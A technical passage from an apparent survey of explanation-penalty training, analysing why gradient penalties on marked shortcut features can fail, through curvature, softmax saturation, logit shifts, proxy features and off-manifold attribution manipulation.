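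If only one of the two versions of an input is in the training data, the slope is 0 at one end only, and the limit doubles to $Md^2/2$. This is the usual situation with photographs, since a dataset rarely contains the same lesion with and without a patch. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make the same point for many features at once. If $v$ is a change to the marked features, the output changes by approximately

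$$\nabla f(x)^{\top} v + \tfrac12\, v^{\top} H v$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A gradient penalty shrinks the first term. The second term grows with the square of the change and can be large even when the first is zero.

The failure occurs easily with cues that are either present or absent. The two values lie far apart and the training data contain nothing in between, so the classification loss does not constrain the function there, and it can change steeply. The failure was harder to produce with the decoy digits, because the ten shades of their corner squares were only 25 grey levels apart. A network that was flat at every shade and still distinguished neighbouring shades would need about 100 times as much curvature, $(255/25)^2 \approx 104$, as one that separates a black square from a white one by the same change in output. This may be one reason the gradient penalty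 worked so well in that experiment.

The skin-lesion images are closer to the easy case. Ghitu and colleagues note that only the benign images with a patch come with masks. The penalty therefore applies to the network's gradients only where the patch is present. It discourages the network from responding to a slightly brighter or redder patch, but not directly from responding to the patch's disappearance.

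Text is an even clearer case because one word can't change gradually into another. A network represents each word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and a gradient penalty for text acts on the slopes with respect to those numbers. Ghitu and colleagues built a dataset of film reviews in which every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Replacing one name with the other makes the input jump from one embedding to another, but the slope at "spielberg" measures how the network responds to tiny shifts of the embedding, which generally don't correspond to any word.

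In ordinary networks, slopes can also change over much shorter distances than these. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to photographs that left the network's output almost the same but made the gradient map resemble one they had chosen in advance. They traced this to curvature. For networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, they proved that the direction of the gradient changes between two inputs with equal output by at most the maximum curvature times the distance between them along the surface of constant output. A small gradient at a training example is therefore weak evidence about nearby inputs unless the function is smooth. One response is to control the gradient over a region around each example, as in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), whose penalty reaches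 zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the region.

### A boundary that is vertical only near the data

Heo and colleagues produced the failure in a small three-layer neural network. They trained it on labelled points in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate is the core feature and the vertical coordinate is the shortcut. A model that ignores the shortcut should therefore have vertical decision boundaries. They penalised the derivative with respect to the vertical coordinate and varied only the strength of weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

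Without weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical around every training point, as the penalty requires. Elsewhere it curved, so moving a point straight up or down could change its predicted class. With a weight-decay strength of 1, the boundary straightened. Training the network to be robust to changes across a range of the vertical coordinate produced a nearly vertical pair of lines even without weight decay.

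The experiment uses one artificial dataset, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. It is useful because the network learned the curved boundary by ordinary training, whereas $G$ was written by hand. It also suggests that when a gradient penalty works, weight decay may be partly responsible.

### Theorem 1 and its setting

Heo and colleagues support this interpretation with a theorem about *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Fitting it to data gives more weight to functions that agree with the observations, and the prediction is the average of the resulting distribution. They consider a regression task with a core feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. Before any data come in, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

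$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\left(-\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(x_i - \tilde x_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\right)$$

The *length scale* $\theta_i$ sets how quickly the function can vary along feature $i$, so longer length scales give smoother functions. Function values at two inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales.

Heo and colleagues let the length scales vary by giving each $\theta_i^{-2}$ a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers, with parameters $a$ and $b$ (their $\alpha$ and $\beta$). Its average is $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ favours long length scales. The same distribution applies to both features, so choosing $a$ and $b$ to favour a smooth response to the shortcut also favours a smooth response to the core feature.

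To represent a gradient penalty that has done its job perfectly, they add the condition $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 0$ at every training example. Differentiation is a linear operation, so a Gaussian process can treat these conditions as additional observations. Theorem 1 states that shifting the shortcut by $\delta$ then changes the prediction as follows:

$$f(x + [0, \delta]^{\top}) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\right)$$

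The symbol $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and omits constants. The right-hand side is proportional to the shift and to $a/b$, even though the slope is zero at every training example. Heo and colleagues conclude that keeping the response to the shortcut small everywhere requires a very small $a/b$, which means requiring very smooth functions.

A smaller version of this setting has an exact solution. Take two training examples, $(1, 1)$ with label 1 and $(-1, -1)$ with label −1, so that the core feature and the shortcut predict the label equally well. Use one fixed length scale $\theta$ for both features. Now flip the shortcut in the positive example, which gives the input $(1, -1)$. A model that uses only the core feature would still output 1, and a model that uses only the shortcut would output −1. The Gaussian process with zero slopes at both examples outputs

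$$f(1, -1) = \frac{2u\,e^{-2u}}{\sinh(4u) - 2u}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{\theta^2}$$

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine.

| Length scale $\theta$ | Output after the flip, no slope condition | Output after the flip, zero slopes at both examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.97 |

Without the slope condition, the output after the flip is 0 at every length scale because the new input is equally far from both examples. Smoothness alone therefore does not favour the core feature here. When the length scale is short, the slope condition has almost no effect because its influence fades before it reaches the flipped input. Combining the slope condition with a long length scale nearly eliminates the dependence on the shortcut.

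They can do so only because the core feature offers another way to fit the labels. If the core feature is missing and the labels follow the shortcut, the fitted function approaches $G(s) = (3s - s^3)/2$ as the length scale grows. The function is then very smooth and has zero slope at both examples, but its output still reverses when the shortcut flips.

### What the theorem leaves open for neural networks

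Even for Gaussian processes, a positive lower bound on $f(x + [0,\delta]^{\top}) - f(x)$ cannot hold for every dataset, because changing the sign of every label also changes the sign of the fitted function. The constant hidden in $\Theta$ must therefore have a sign that depends on the data, and the result makes more sense as a statement about the size of the change. The proof also treats some coefficients as constants although they depend on the length scales. In addition, a shrinking lower bound does not guarantee that the change itself shrinks, as the case without a core feature shows.

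The proof also assumes that the distance from $x$ to each training example, measured along the shortcut, is much larger than the shift $\delta$. The theorem therefore covers small shifts at inputs far from the training data, but not the removal of the patch from a training example.

The theorem also does not directly cover networks trained by gradient descent, which have no adjustable length scale for each feature. Heo and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse in practice, because the available tools, such as weight decay, impose smoothness on the whole function. The analogy between weight decay and a long length scale is plausible, but they are different constraints, and the theorem does not prove that a network needs a given amount of weight decay.

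Heo and colleagues give a separate result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They state that if the marked gradients are zero at a training example, the output changes in proportion to the size of the change in the marked features times the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay shrinks. Their derivation, however, supports only an upper limit on the change in output, so it shows that small weights keep the response to the shortcut small but leaves open whether large weights make it large. The same limit holds without any gradient penalty, so it is a better explanation of why weight decay helps than of why the penalty fails.

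### Why smoothing also costs use of the core features

Weight decay does not distinguish weights that carry the shortcut from those that carry the core features. Ghitu and colleagues argue that it therefore also hampers learning from the core features. The curvature limit shows how this can happen. Suppose the shortcut takes the values −1 and 1, the output's slope with respect to the shortcut is zero at both, and flipping the shortcut must not move the output from 1 to below 0. With $d = 2$, the limit $Md^2/4$ equals $M$, so a curvature of at most 1 is enough.

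Suppose that the correct output goes from 1 to −1 and back to 1 as a core feature increases in equal steps of size $h$. A function that passes through these three points must have a curvature of at least $4/h^2$ somewhere. If the curvature cannot exceed 1, each step must be at least 2 units long, which is the distance between the two values of the shortcut, so the model cannot learn any finer pattern in the core feature. This limit would matter little if the core feature had a simple, nearly linear relation to the label, but the texture and border of a skin lesion probably don't have such a relation to malignancy.

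The gradient penalty can itself cause some of this smoothing. Heo and colleagues observed that training can lower the scores of marked features by lowering all scores, unless the method normalises them. They measured the effect on images in which one half shows a digit and the other half, which is marked, reveals the label by its colour. For the best network trained with a gradient penalty, the median gradient size over the marked half was 0.0023, and the median ratio of gradient size in the marked half to that in the digit half was 0.26. For a network trained to withstand changes in the marked half, the figures were 6.7 and 0.05. The penalised network had far smaller gradients on the shortcut, but its gradients on the digit were tiny too, so its shortcut gradients were larger relative to its digit gradients than in the other network.

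Ghitu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the skin-lesion photographs. They calculated how widely the gradient at marked and unmarked pixels could vary under small changes to the marked pixels. For marked pixels, this range was 0.42 under ordinary training and 0.0017 under the gradient penalty with weight decay. The ratio of the marked range to the unmarked range fell only from 0.93 to 0.84, so most of the apparent improvement came from the range shrinking for all pixels. They concluded that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch.

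Because of this trade-off, experimenters have to tune weight decay. Heo and colleagues tried strengths from 0.0001 to 10 for the gradient penalty. Tuning makes it harder to tell how much of a measured improvement comes from the masks. When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from part of the training data and left weight decay unchanged, worst-group accuracy barely varied with the share of masks for any method that used weight decay. They suspected that weight decay had been the main source of robustness in much of the earlier work, or at least indispensable to it.

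A few masks may also be enough. In the experiment with tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues could switch the network's rule with only 50 annotated examples, 0.2% of the data, provided that every training batch included some of them. Separating these explanations would require comparing networks with the same weight decay, with and without the gradient penalty. In their later tests, Ghitu and colleagues instead reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, and accuracy with the gradient penalty fell quickly as masks became scarcer. Because weight decay and the share of masks fell together, this result does not show which reduction lowered the accuracy.

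## How the penalised score can fall without the decision changing

A classifier has several outputs, and a gradient penalty takes different values depending on which of them the program differentiates. The last layer of a network produces one number per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

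The class with the largest logit gets the highest probability, so the decision depends only on the differences between logits. Ross and colleagues differentiated the summed log-probabilities and did not explore penalties on specific classes. Ghitu and colleagues restate the penalty with the gradient of the network output $f$ instead. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, compare the original penalty with GradMask, which differentiates the difference between two logits. Two papers that report results for a gradient penalty may therefore have penalised different quantities.

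### Two classes

Let $z$ be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, $z'$ its derivative with respect to a marked feature, and $p$ the probability of the true class. The decision changes when $z$ crosses 0, so $z'$ measures how fast the feature moves an example towards or away from the boundary. Since $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)z', \qquad \frac{d\log p}{dx} = (1-p)z', \qquad \frac{d\log(1-p)}{dx} = -pz'$$

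Adding the last two gives $(1-2p)z'$, the slope of the summed log-probabilities. The penalties are the squares of these slopes.

| Output differentiated | Penalty | Value at $z' = 4$, $p = 0.99$ | When it vanishes, apart from $z' = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probabilities | $((1-2p)z')^2$ | 15.4 | at $p = 1/2$ |
| Log-probability of the true class | $((1-p)z')^2$ | 0.0016 | as $p$ approaches 1 |
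| Probability of the true class | $(p(1-p)z')^2$ | 0.0016 | as $p$ approaches 0 or 1 |
| Difference between the logits | $(z')^2$ | 16 | never |

Every row has the same network, image and response to the feature, yet the highest values are about 10,000 times the lowest. A researcher who penalised the true class's probability would find almost nothing to correct.

Training can exploit this. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, because it does not affect which logit is largest. But it changes both $p$ and $z'$:

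| All logits multiplied by | $p$ | $z'$ | Penalty on summed log-probabilities | Penalty on the true class's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 15.4 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 8 | 64.0 | 0.0000007 |

Doubling the logits makes the penalty on the true class's log-probability more than 2,000 times smaller, even though the logit difference becomes twice as sensitive to the shortcut. The classification loss also falls when a correctly classified example becomes more confident, so larger logits reduce both terms, and only weight decay counteracts their growth. On misclassified examples, doubling the logits instead raises the penalty, from 15.7 to about 64 at $p = 0.01$. The problem is therefore worst once a network fits all of its marked training examples.

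The summed log-probabilities behave in the opposite way. Halving the logits cuts their penalty to about a sixth, again without changing any decision, but raises the classification loss from 0.01 to 0.10. Whether the total loss falls depends on the penalty strength $\lambda_1$.

An experiment on adversarial robustness shows that a vanishing gradient can be misleading. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested defences against small image changes designed to cause errors. One defence, defensive distillation, divides the logits by a constant (here 50) during training but not during use, so the trained network produces very large logits. On handwritten digits, the gradient of the true class's log-probability vanished for most images. An attack that followed this gradient left the images unchanged, so the network looked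 robust. But images altered to fool other networks still fooled it, and its gradients for the wrong classes were many orders of magnitude larger than those of any other network tested. Its average gradient for the true class was also the highest of all the networks compared, because the gradient exploded on a minority of images, which a median would have hidden.

Ross and Doshi-Velez call the slope of the summed log-probabilities "certainty sensitivity", because the sum reflects how far a prediction is from uniform. The penalty vanishes at $p = 1/2$ because the sum is greatest when the probabilities are equal, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum, however steep the logits are. The examples closest to the boundary, where a small change could flip the decision, therefore receive almost no penalty. This matters less once the network is confident about most training examples, since the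 penalty then approaches $(z')^2$. For two classes and confident predictions, penalising the sum, as Ross and colleagues do, is much safer than penalising the true class alone.

Experiments have not settled which output's gradients are best to penalise. On photographs of house numbers, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that using the true class's log-probability gave slightly better accuracy under attack than using the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes, which sometimes made training unstable. However, they penalised gradients over the whole image rather than over a marked shortcut. Viviano and colleagues trained networks to tell one cross from two while a box in the corner revealed the answer. Penalties on the summed log-probabilities and on the logit difference both kept the networks from depending entirely on the box, but they also made training unstable, and neither led to the best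 possible performance.

### Three or more classes

With more classes, slopes can cancel even when the network is confident. If $z_k'$ is the derivative of logit $k$ with respect to a marked feature, the slope of the summed log-probabilities is

$$s' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k' - K\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k z_k'$$

The penalty is zero whenever the plain average of the logit slopes equals their probability-weighted average. $K$ logits have $K - 1$ independent differences, and at each example the penalty restricts only one combination of the slopes of these differences, leaving the other $K - 2$ unrestricted. Two classes have only one difference, so this freedom requires at least three classes.

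This example is derived from the formula, not taken from a published experiment. Let the logit slopes be $(0, a, -a)$ and the probabilities $(1 - 2e,\; e,\; e)$, where $e$ is small and the first class is the true one. The slopes sum to $0 + a - a = 0$, and their probability-weighted sum is $ea - ea = 0$. The penalty is therefore exactly 0 for any $a$, although the second logit rises relative to the first at rate $a$ and relative to the third at rate $2a$. Penalising the true class alone does not help, because its probability also has zero slope when the third class loses exactly as much probability as the second gains.

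The effect on decisions can be large. Take $e = 0.01$ and $a = 4$, and suppose the logits are linear in the feature. The first class's logit then exceeds each of the others by $\log 98 \approx 4.58$. Raising the feature by 1.15 units changes the decision to the second class, and lowering it by the same amount changes it to the third. A shortcut could produce this pattern if, for example, bluer calibration patches were associated with one disease and redder patches with another.

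The cancellation is exact only at that point. Half a unit away, the penalty is about 0.7, so training would have to keep many examples close to such points. Results on the decoy digits suggest this may be difficult. A brighter corner square codes for a smaller digit, so brightening the square beside a 5 should favour 4 over 6, much as in the three-class example. The penalty on the summed log-probabilities still restored the network's accuracy. This may be because cancellation is harder for 0 and 9, which have neighbouring codes on only one side, and the same weights process all ten digits.

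*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same kind of cancellation in a sum of logits. Its method, which needs no pixel masks, finds a direction that represents the shortcut in one of the network's internal layers and penalises the output's response to movement along it. Before summing the logits, the method multiplies each one by a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, drawn separately for every example. In the three-class example, the slope of the sum is then 0 half of the time and $\pm 2a$ the other half, so the squared penalty averages $2a^2$ instead of 0.

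In Dreyer and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, summing the logits with random signs worked slightly better than a plain sum, and both were more stable than summing log-probabilities. The log-probabilities did well on hand X-rays in which brightness was the shortcut, but failed to remove the dependence on a timestamp added to ImageNet photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the X-ray task has only five age groups, so far more terms could cancel in the ImageNet sum. Dreyer and colleagues did not test whether cancellation caused the failure, and a penalty on marked pixels might behave differently.

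### Adding the same function to every logit

Logits avoid the saturation problem but have another weakness, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe. Add any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit:

$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x), \qquad \tilde p_k = \frac{e^{g}e^{z_k}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

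Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g}$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities, decisions and classification loss stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Training can easily satisfy a penalty on a single logit by subtracting the same amount from every logit, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose the logits for "benign" and "malignant" are $2s$ and $-2s$, where $s$ is the shortcut. Subtracting $2s$ from both gives $0$ and $-4s$. The "benign" logit no longer depends on the shortcut, but the difference between the logits is still $4s$. More generally, subtracting the largest logit from all of them fixes the predicted class's logit and its gradient at 0 for every input. A ReLU network can compute this maximum exactly, since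 $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After the network was deliberately altered, saliency maps based on its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whichever class the network chose, while maps based on its probabilities did not change. This shows that the shift is possible in a large network, but not that ordinary training produces it. However, a penalty on a single logit rewards the shift.

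Each of the slopes above is a weighted sum of logit slopes, $\sum_k w_k z_k'$. Adding $g$ to every logit changes this sum by $g'\sum_k w_k$, so the penalty is immune to this change if the weights add up to zero.

| Output differentiated | Weight on logit $k$ | Sum of weights | Immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probabilities | $1 - Kp_k$ | 0 | yes |
| True class's log-probability | $1 - p_k$ for the true class, $-p_k$ for the others | 0 | yes |
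| True class's probability | the weights above, multiplied by $p$ | 0 | yes |
| Difference between two logits | $1$ and $-1$ | 0 | yes |
| One logit | $1$ for that logit, $0$ for the others | 1 | no |
| Plain sum of logits | $1$ | $K$ | no |

With random signs, the weights usually do not add up to zero. A shift can then lower the average penalty by removing the part the logit slopes share, but it cannot remove the differences between them. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before applying the signs would prevent shifts from changing the penalty at all. The average penalty would then be $\sum_k (z_k' - \bar z')^2$, where $\bar z'$ is the mean slope, and this is zero only if the feature has no local effect on any probability. This version, which Dreyer and colleagues did not include in their comparison, would still measure the slope only at the training examples, so it would miss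 a shortcut whose effect lies between them.

The same trade-off arises with saliency maps. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour probabilities, because two networks with identical probabilities can have very different logit gradients. However, they say logits may work better for methods whose gradients vanish when the network is confident. This saturation is a more serious problem for a penalty than for a map, because computing a map leaves the network unchanged, whereas training can lower a penalty on the gradient of the true class's probability by increasing the saturation.

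The shift also affects ablation tests. Painting out a patch could lower every logit, including the "benign" one, by 3 without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests which alter pixels measure changes in probabilities or accuracy as well as logits. They suggest that the common part of the logits may reflect how typical an image is of the training data. If so, a logit could respond to a patch because patches are common in that data, even if the patch doesn't favour either class.

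### Raw and relative scores

Even a penalty on the logit difference, which is immune to the shift and to saturation, can fall because the network has become less sensitive to everything. Let the shortcut $m$ and the core feature $c$ each take the values $-1$ and $1$, and let the logit difference be

$$z = 3m + c$$

Whenever the two features disagree, the decision follows the shortcut. Multiplying $z$ by 0.01 reduces the squared slope for the shortcut from 9 to 0.0009 but changes no decisions. The model $z = 3m + 5c$ has the original slope for the shortcut, but its decision follows the core feature whenever the two disagree. The raw score therefore ranks the rescaled model above this one, even though the rescaled model still follows the shortcut.

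A relative score divides the gradient in the marked region by the gradient elsewhere:

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert A \odot \nabla f(x)\rVert}{\lVert (1 - A) \odot \nabla f(x)\rVert}$$

Here $A$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The ratio is 3 for both the first model and its shrunken copy, and 0.6 for the model in which the core feature outweighs the shortcut. With two classes, using the ratio also removes most of the effect of which output is chosen, because factors such as $1 - 2p$ are the same for every pixel of an image and cancel.

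Heo and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with interval-bound training, which limits how much the output can vary over a range of values for the marked pixels. They trained the models on images of digits beside a colour that revealed the label, and the two scores gave conflicting results. The table lists the median scores and the accuracy on test images whose colour belonged to another label.

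| | Gradient penalty | Interval-bound training |
|---|---|---|
| Median gradient in the marked half | 0.0023 | 6.7 |
| Median ratio of marked half to digit half | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Average test accuracy | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy on the worst digit | 46.2% | 47.6% |

The penalised network's median raw score was about 2,900 times lower than the other network's, but its median ratio was about five times higher. Dividing the median raw score by the median ratio puts the gradient in the digit half at roughly 0.009 for the penalised network and 130 for the other.

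The accuracies suggest that neither score is enough on its own. The two networks performed about equally badly on the worst digit, even though their raw gradients differed enormously and their ratios differed clearly. When Heo and colleagues combined the two training methods, both scores were low, and accuracy on the worst digit rose to 95.0%.

The ratio can also rise while worst-group accuracy improves. Ghitu and colleagues measured the range of the gradients on small images of skin lesions with added squares that revealed the label. The gradient penalty reduced the range for marked pixels only from 6,700 to 5,800, and the ratio of marked to unmarked pixels rose from 0.85 to 0.99. By both measures the penalty had done little or even made matters worse, but worst-group accuracy increased from 48.4% to 68.3%.

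Replacing the raw penalty with a penalty on the ratio would also create a new way to lower the score. For instance, adding $0.01\tanh(1000c)$ to the logit difference would make it steep in the core feature near $c = 0$ but hardly change its value. The ratio would fall sharply for examples with $c$ near 0, while the shortcut would keep almost all of its influence on the decision.

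## Models with the same predictions and different attributions

A penalty can also fall because a model has switched to another feature that carries the same information. Let the marked shortcut $s$ take the values −1 and 1, and suppose that an unmarked feature $t$ equals $s$ in every training example. Near-copies like this are easy to find. For example, if an automatic mask leaves part of a calibration patch uncovered, that part shows that the patch is present about as well as the whole patch does.

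The models $f = s$ and $f = t$ give the same output for every training example. Any mixture $f = ws + (1-w)t$ also gives that output, and its gradient penalty on $s$ is $w^2$.

| Model | Penalty on $s$ | Change when $s$ flips from 1 to −1 | Change when $t$ flips | Change when both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| $(s+t)/2$ | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| $t$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| $3s - 2t$ | 9 | −6 | 4 | −2 |

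Scrambling $s$ alone leaves the accuracy of $f = t$ at 100%, so this ablation test detects no reliance on $s$. Scrambling $s$ and $t$ together lowers the accuracy to 50% if the labels are balanced.

The low score for $s$ is correct, since $f = t$ doesn't respond to $s$, but the mask is incomplete because it omits the copy, $t$. In the cubic example, by contrast, $s$ determined every output of $G(s)$, and the zero slopes hid this.

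Weight decay determines which mixture a linear model learns. Suppose that the weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ must add up to 1 to fit the labels, and that training minimises $\mu(w_s^2 + w_t^2) + \lambda w_s^2$, where $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay and $\lambda$ that of the gradient penalty. The solution is

$$w_s = \frac{\mu}{\lambda + 2\mu}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\lambda + \mu}{\lambda + 2\mu}$$

Without the penalty, each copy gets a weight of one half. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_s$ approaches 0 and $w_t$ approaches 1, so the penalty shifts weight from $w_s$ to $w_t$ without changing their sum.

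The result is somewhat better when a core feature $c$ also matches the label in training. Weight decay alone gives one third of the weight to each of $c$, $s$ and $t$. A very strong penalty on $s$ leaves one half on $c$ and one half on $t$. On an example where the shortcut misleads, so that $s = t = -c$, the unpenalised model follows the shortcut by two thirds to one third, while the penalised model's two weights cancel exactly and it favours neither label. The penalty has reduced the total weight on the shortcut but raised the weight on its unmarked copy, $t$.

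### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, derive this effect for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang study the set with the smallest sum of squared weights because gradient descent tends towards it.

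In their example, the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, where the $z_i$ are core features, and there are two shortcuts, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so both shortcuts equal 1 and the label is 2. With both shortcuts available, the model gives a weight of 2/3 to $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ alike. After the removal of $s_2$, it gives a weight of 1 to $z_1$ and 1 to $s_1$. Their general formula for the weight on $s_1$ has the form

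$$w_1 = \frac{a - w_2\, b}{1 + q}$$

where $a$ measures how closely $s_1$ goes with the label in the training data, $b$ measures how closely it goes with $s_2$, and $q$ is the squared size of $s_1$. In the example $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $q = 1$, so $w_1 = (2 - w_2)/2$, which rises from 2/3 to 1 when $w_2$ drops from 2/3 to 0. If the two shortcuts were negatively related in the training data and $w_2$ were positive, removing $s_2$ would lower $w_1$ instead.

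The new weights help on some inputs and hurt on others. Since $s_1$ contains $-3z_2$, the model's effective weight on $z_2$ goes from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2. Its effective weight on $z_3$ goes from −2 to 0, which is closer. Khani and Liang remove the feature instead of penalising its gradient, but in a linear model a feature's gradient is its weight, so an extremely strong penalty has the same effect as removing the feature.

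Khani and Liang also tested the effect on photographs of celebrities, using a small neural network that predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick. The shortcuts were hair colour and earrings. To measure reliance on earrings, they gave each photograph whichever earring value was worst for the network and recorded the accuracy. Removing hair colour lowered this accuracy from 68.5% to 66.7%, while ordinary accuracy barely changed (83.9% and 83.5%). Among people who wore earrings but no lipstick, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, then rose to 59.1% when they removed the earrings feature as well. The drops agree with the theory, but they are small and come from one dataset with 1,000 labelled examples.

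### A theorem about data on a surface

Exact copies are one case in which training data leave part of a model's behaviour open. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, since most arrays look like static. Researchers often assume that realistic inputs lie on or near a surface $S$ whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the number of input features $D$. A training set specifies what a model should do on $S$ but not elsewhere. For the two copies, the input space is a plane and $S$ is the line $s = t$.

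Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that this leaves almost all of the gradient open as well. Take any model $g$ with bounded slopes and any desired explanation $h$, which assigns a score to every feature of every input. Their theorem states that another model $\tilde g$ exists such that, for every $x$ on $S$,

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g(x)}{\partial x_i} - h_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

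The two models therefore have the same training, validation and test error, although the gradient of $\tilde g$ nearly matches a target explanation chosen in advance. The size of the remaining mismatch depends on a convention in the proof, which rescales slopes and target scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The proof constructs $\tilde g$. Near any point of $S$, choose coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_d$ that run along the surface and $v_1, \dots, v_{D-d}$ that lead away from it, with every $v_j$ equal to 0 on the surface itself. Then define

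$$\tilde g(u, v) = g(u, 0) + \sum_{j} h_j(u)\, v_j$$

The added terms vanish on the surface $S$, so the outputs agree there. The slope in direction $v_j$ is $h_j(u)$, as desired. A curved surface may need several overlapping coordinate systems, so the proof blends the local versions of $\tilde g$ with smooth weights that add up to 1. All the versions agree on $S$, so blending them doesn't change the outputs or the chosen slopes there. $D - d$ components of the gradient match the target exactly, and each of the other $d$ differs from it by at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most $d/D$.

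Anders and colleagues approximated the surface around each image of a digit or clothing item by a flat piece with 30 dimensions. These images have 784 pixels, so the bound would be about 0.04.

The idea came from an experiment by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who trained image classifiers to produce misleading attribution maps in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. According to Anders and colleagues, this training could move the most relevant pixels to other positions or increase the total relevance of a chosen region, with only a very mild drop in accuracy. Heo and colleagues' method used the gradient of the correct class's logit. Shifting all the logits by the same amount can change this gradient without changing any decision.

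Anders and colleagues fine-tuned networks to keep their original outputs while producing attribution maps that all show the number 42. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the manipulated maps scored about 0.8 against this target, including on test images. The researchers report that the same manipulated network produced misleading maps under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. Accuracy fell by at most 0.13 percentage points on digits and 0.24 on clothing. It fell by up to 0.94 points on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, so the manipulated network only approximately matched the original there.

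### Which slopes cannot change

The models $g$ and $\tilde g$ have equal outputs everywhere on $S$, so their slopes in directions along $S$ are also equal. Their slopes can differ only in directions that lead away from $S$. This restriction matters for explanation penalties because they penalize large slopes at particular marked features, while the theorem bounds an average over all features.

By linear algebra, a model can have zero slope for every marked feature at a given input without changing its outputs on the surface if and only if its output is already flat there along every surface direction that moves only marked features. On the line $s = t$, no direction moves $s$ alone, so the slope for $s$ can take any value without changing the outputs on the line. If the data also contained examples in which $s$ varied gradually while $t$ stayed fixed, the surface would include that direction,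 and a model that responded to the variation would have to change its outputs to satisfy the penalty.

Anders and colleagues give an example that illustrates both sides of this condition. A bank decides on loans using a score that adds 0.9 times the applicant's sex (1 for men, −1 for women) to 0.1 times their income, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then includes the tax paid as a third feature. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is always 0, and adding 1,000 times this expression to the score changes no decision.

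| | Sex | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either model, slopes along the surface only | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The weights are the gradients of the score. Sex accounts for 90% of their total size in the original model and less than 0.1% in the manipulated one, so an auditor who compares features would think that only money mattered. But the gradient for sex is still 0.9. The manipulation couldn't lower it because sex varies independently of income in this example, so the surface includes a direction along which only sex changes. The manipulation would make sex look unimportant relative to other features, but it wouldn't lower a raw gradient penalty on sex. To lower that penalty without changing its decisions, the bank would need a feature that serves as a proxy for sex, as $t$ does for $s$.

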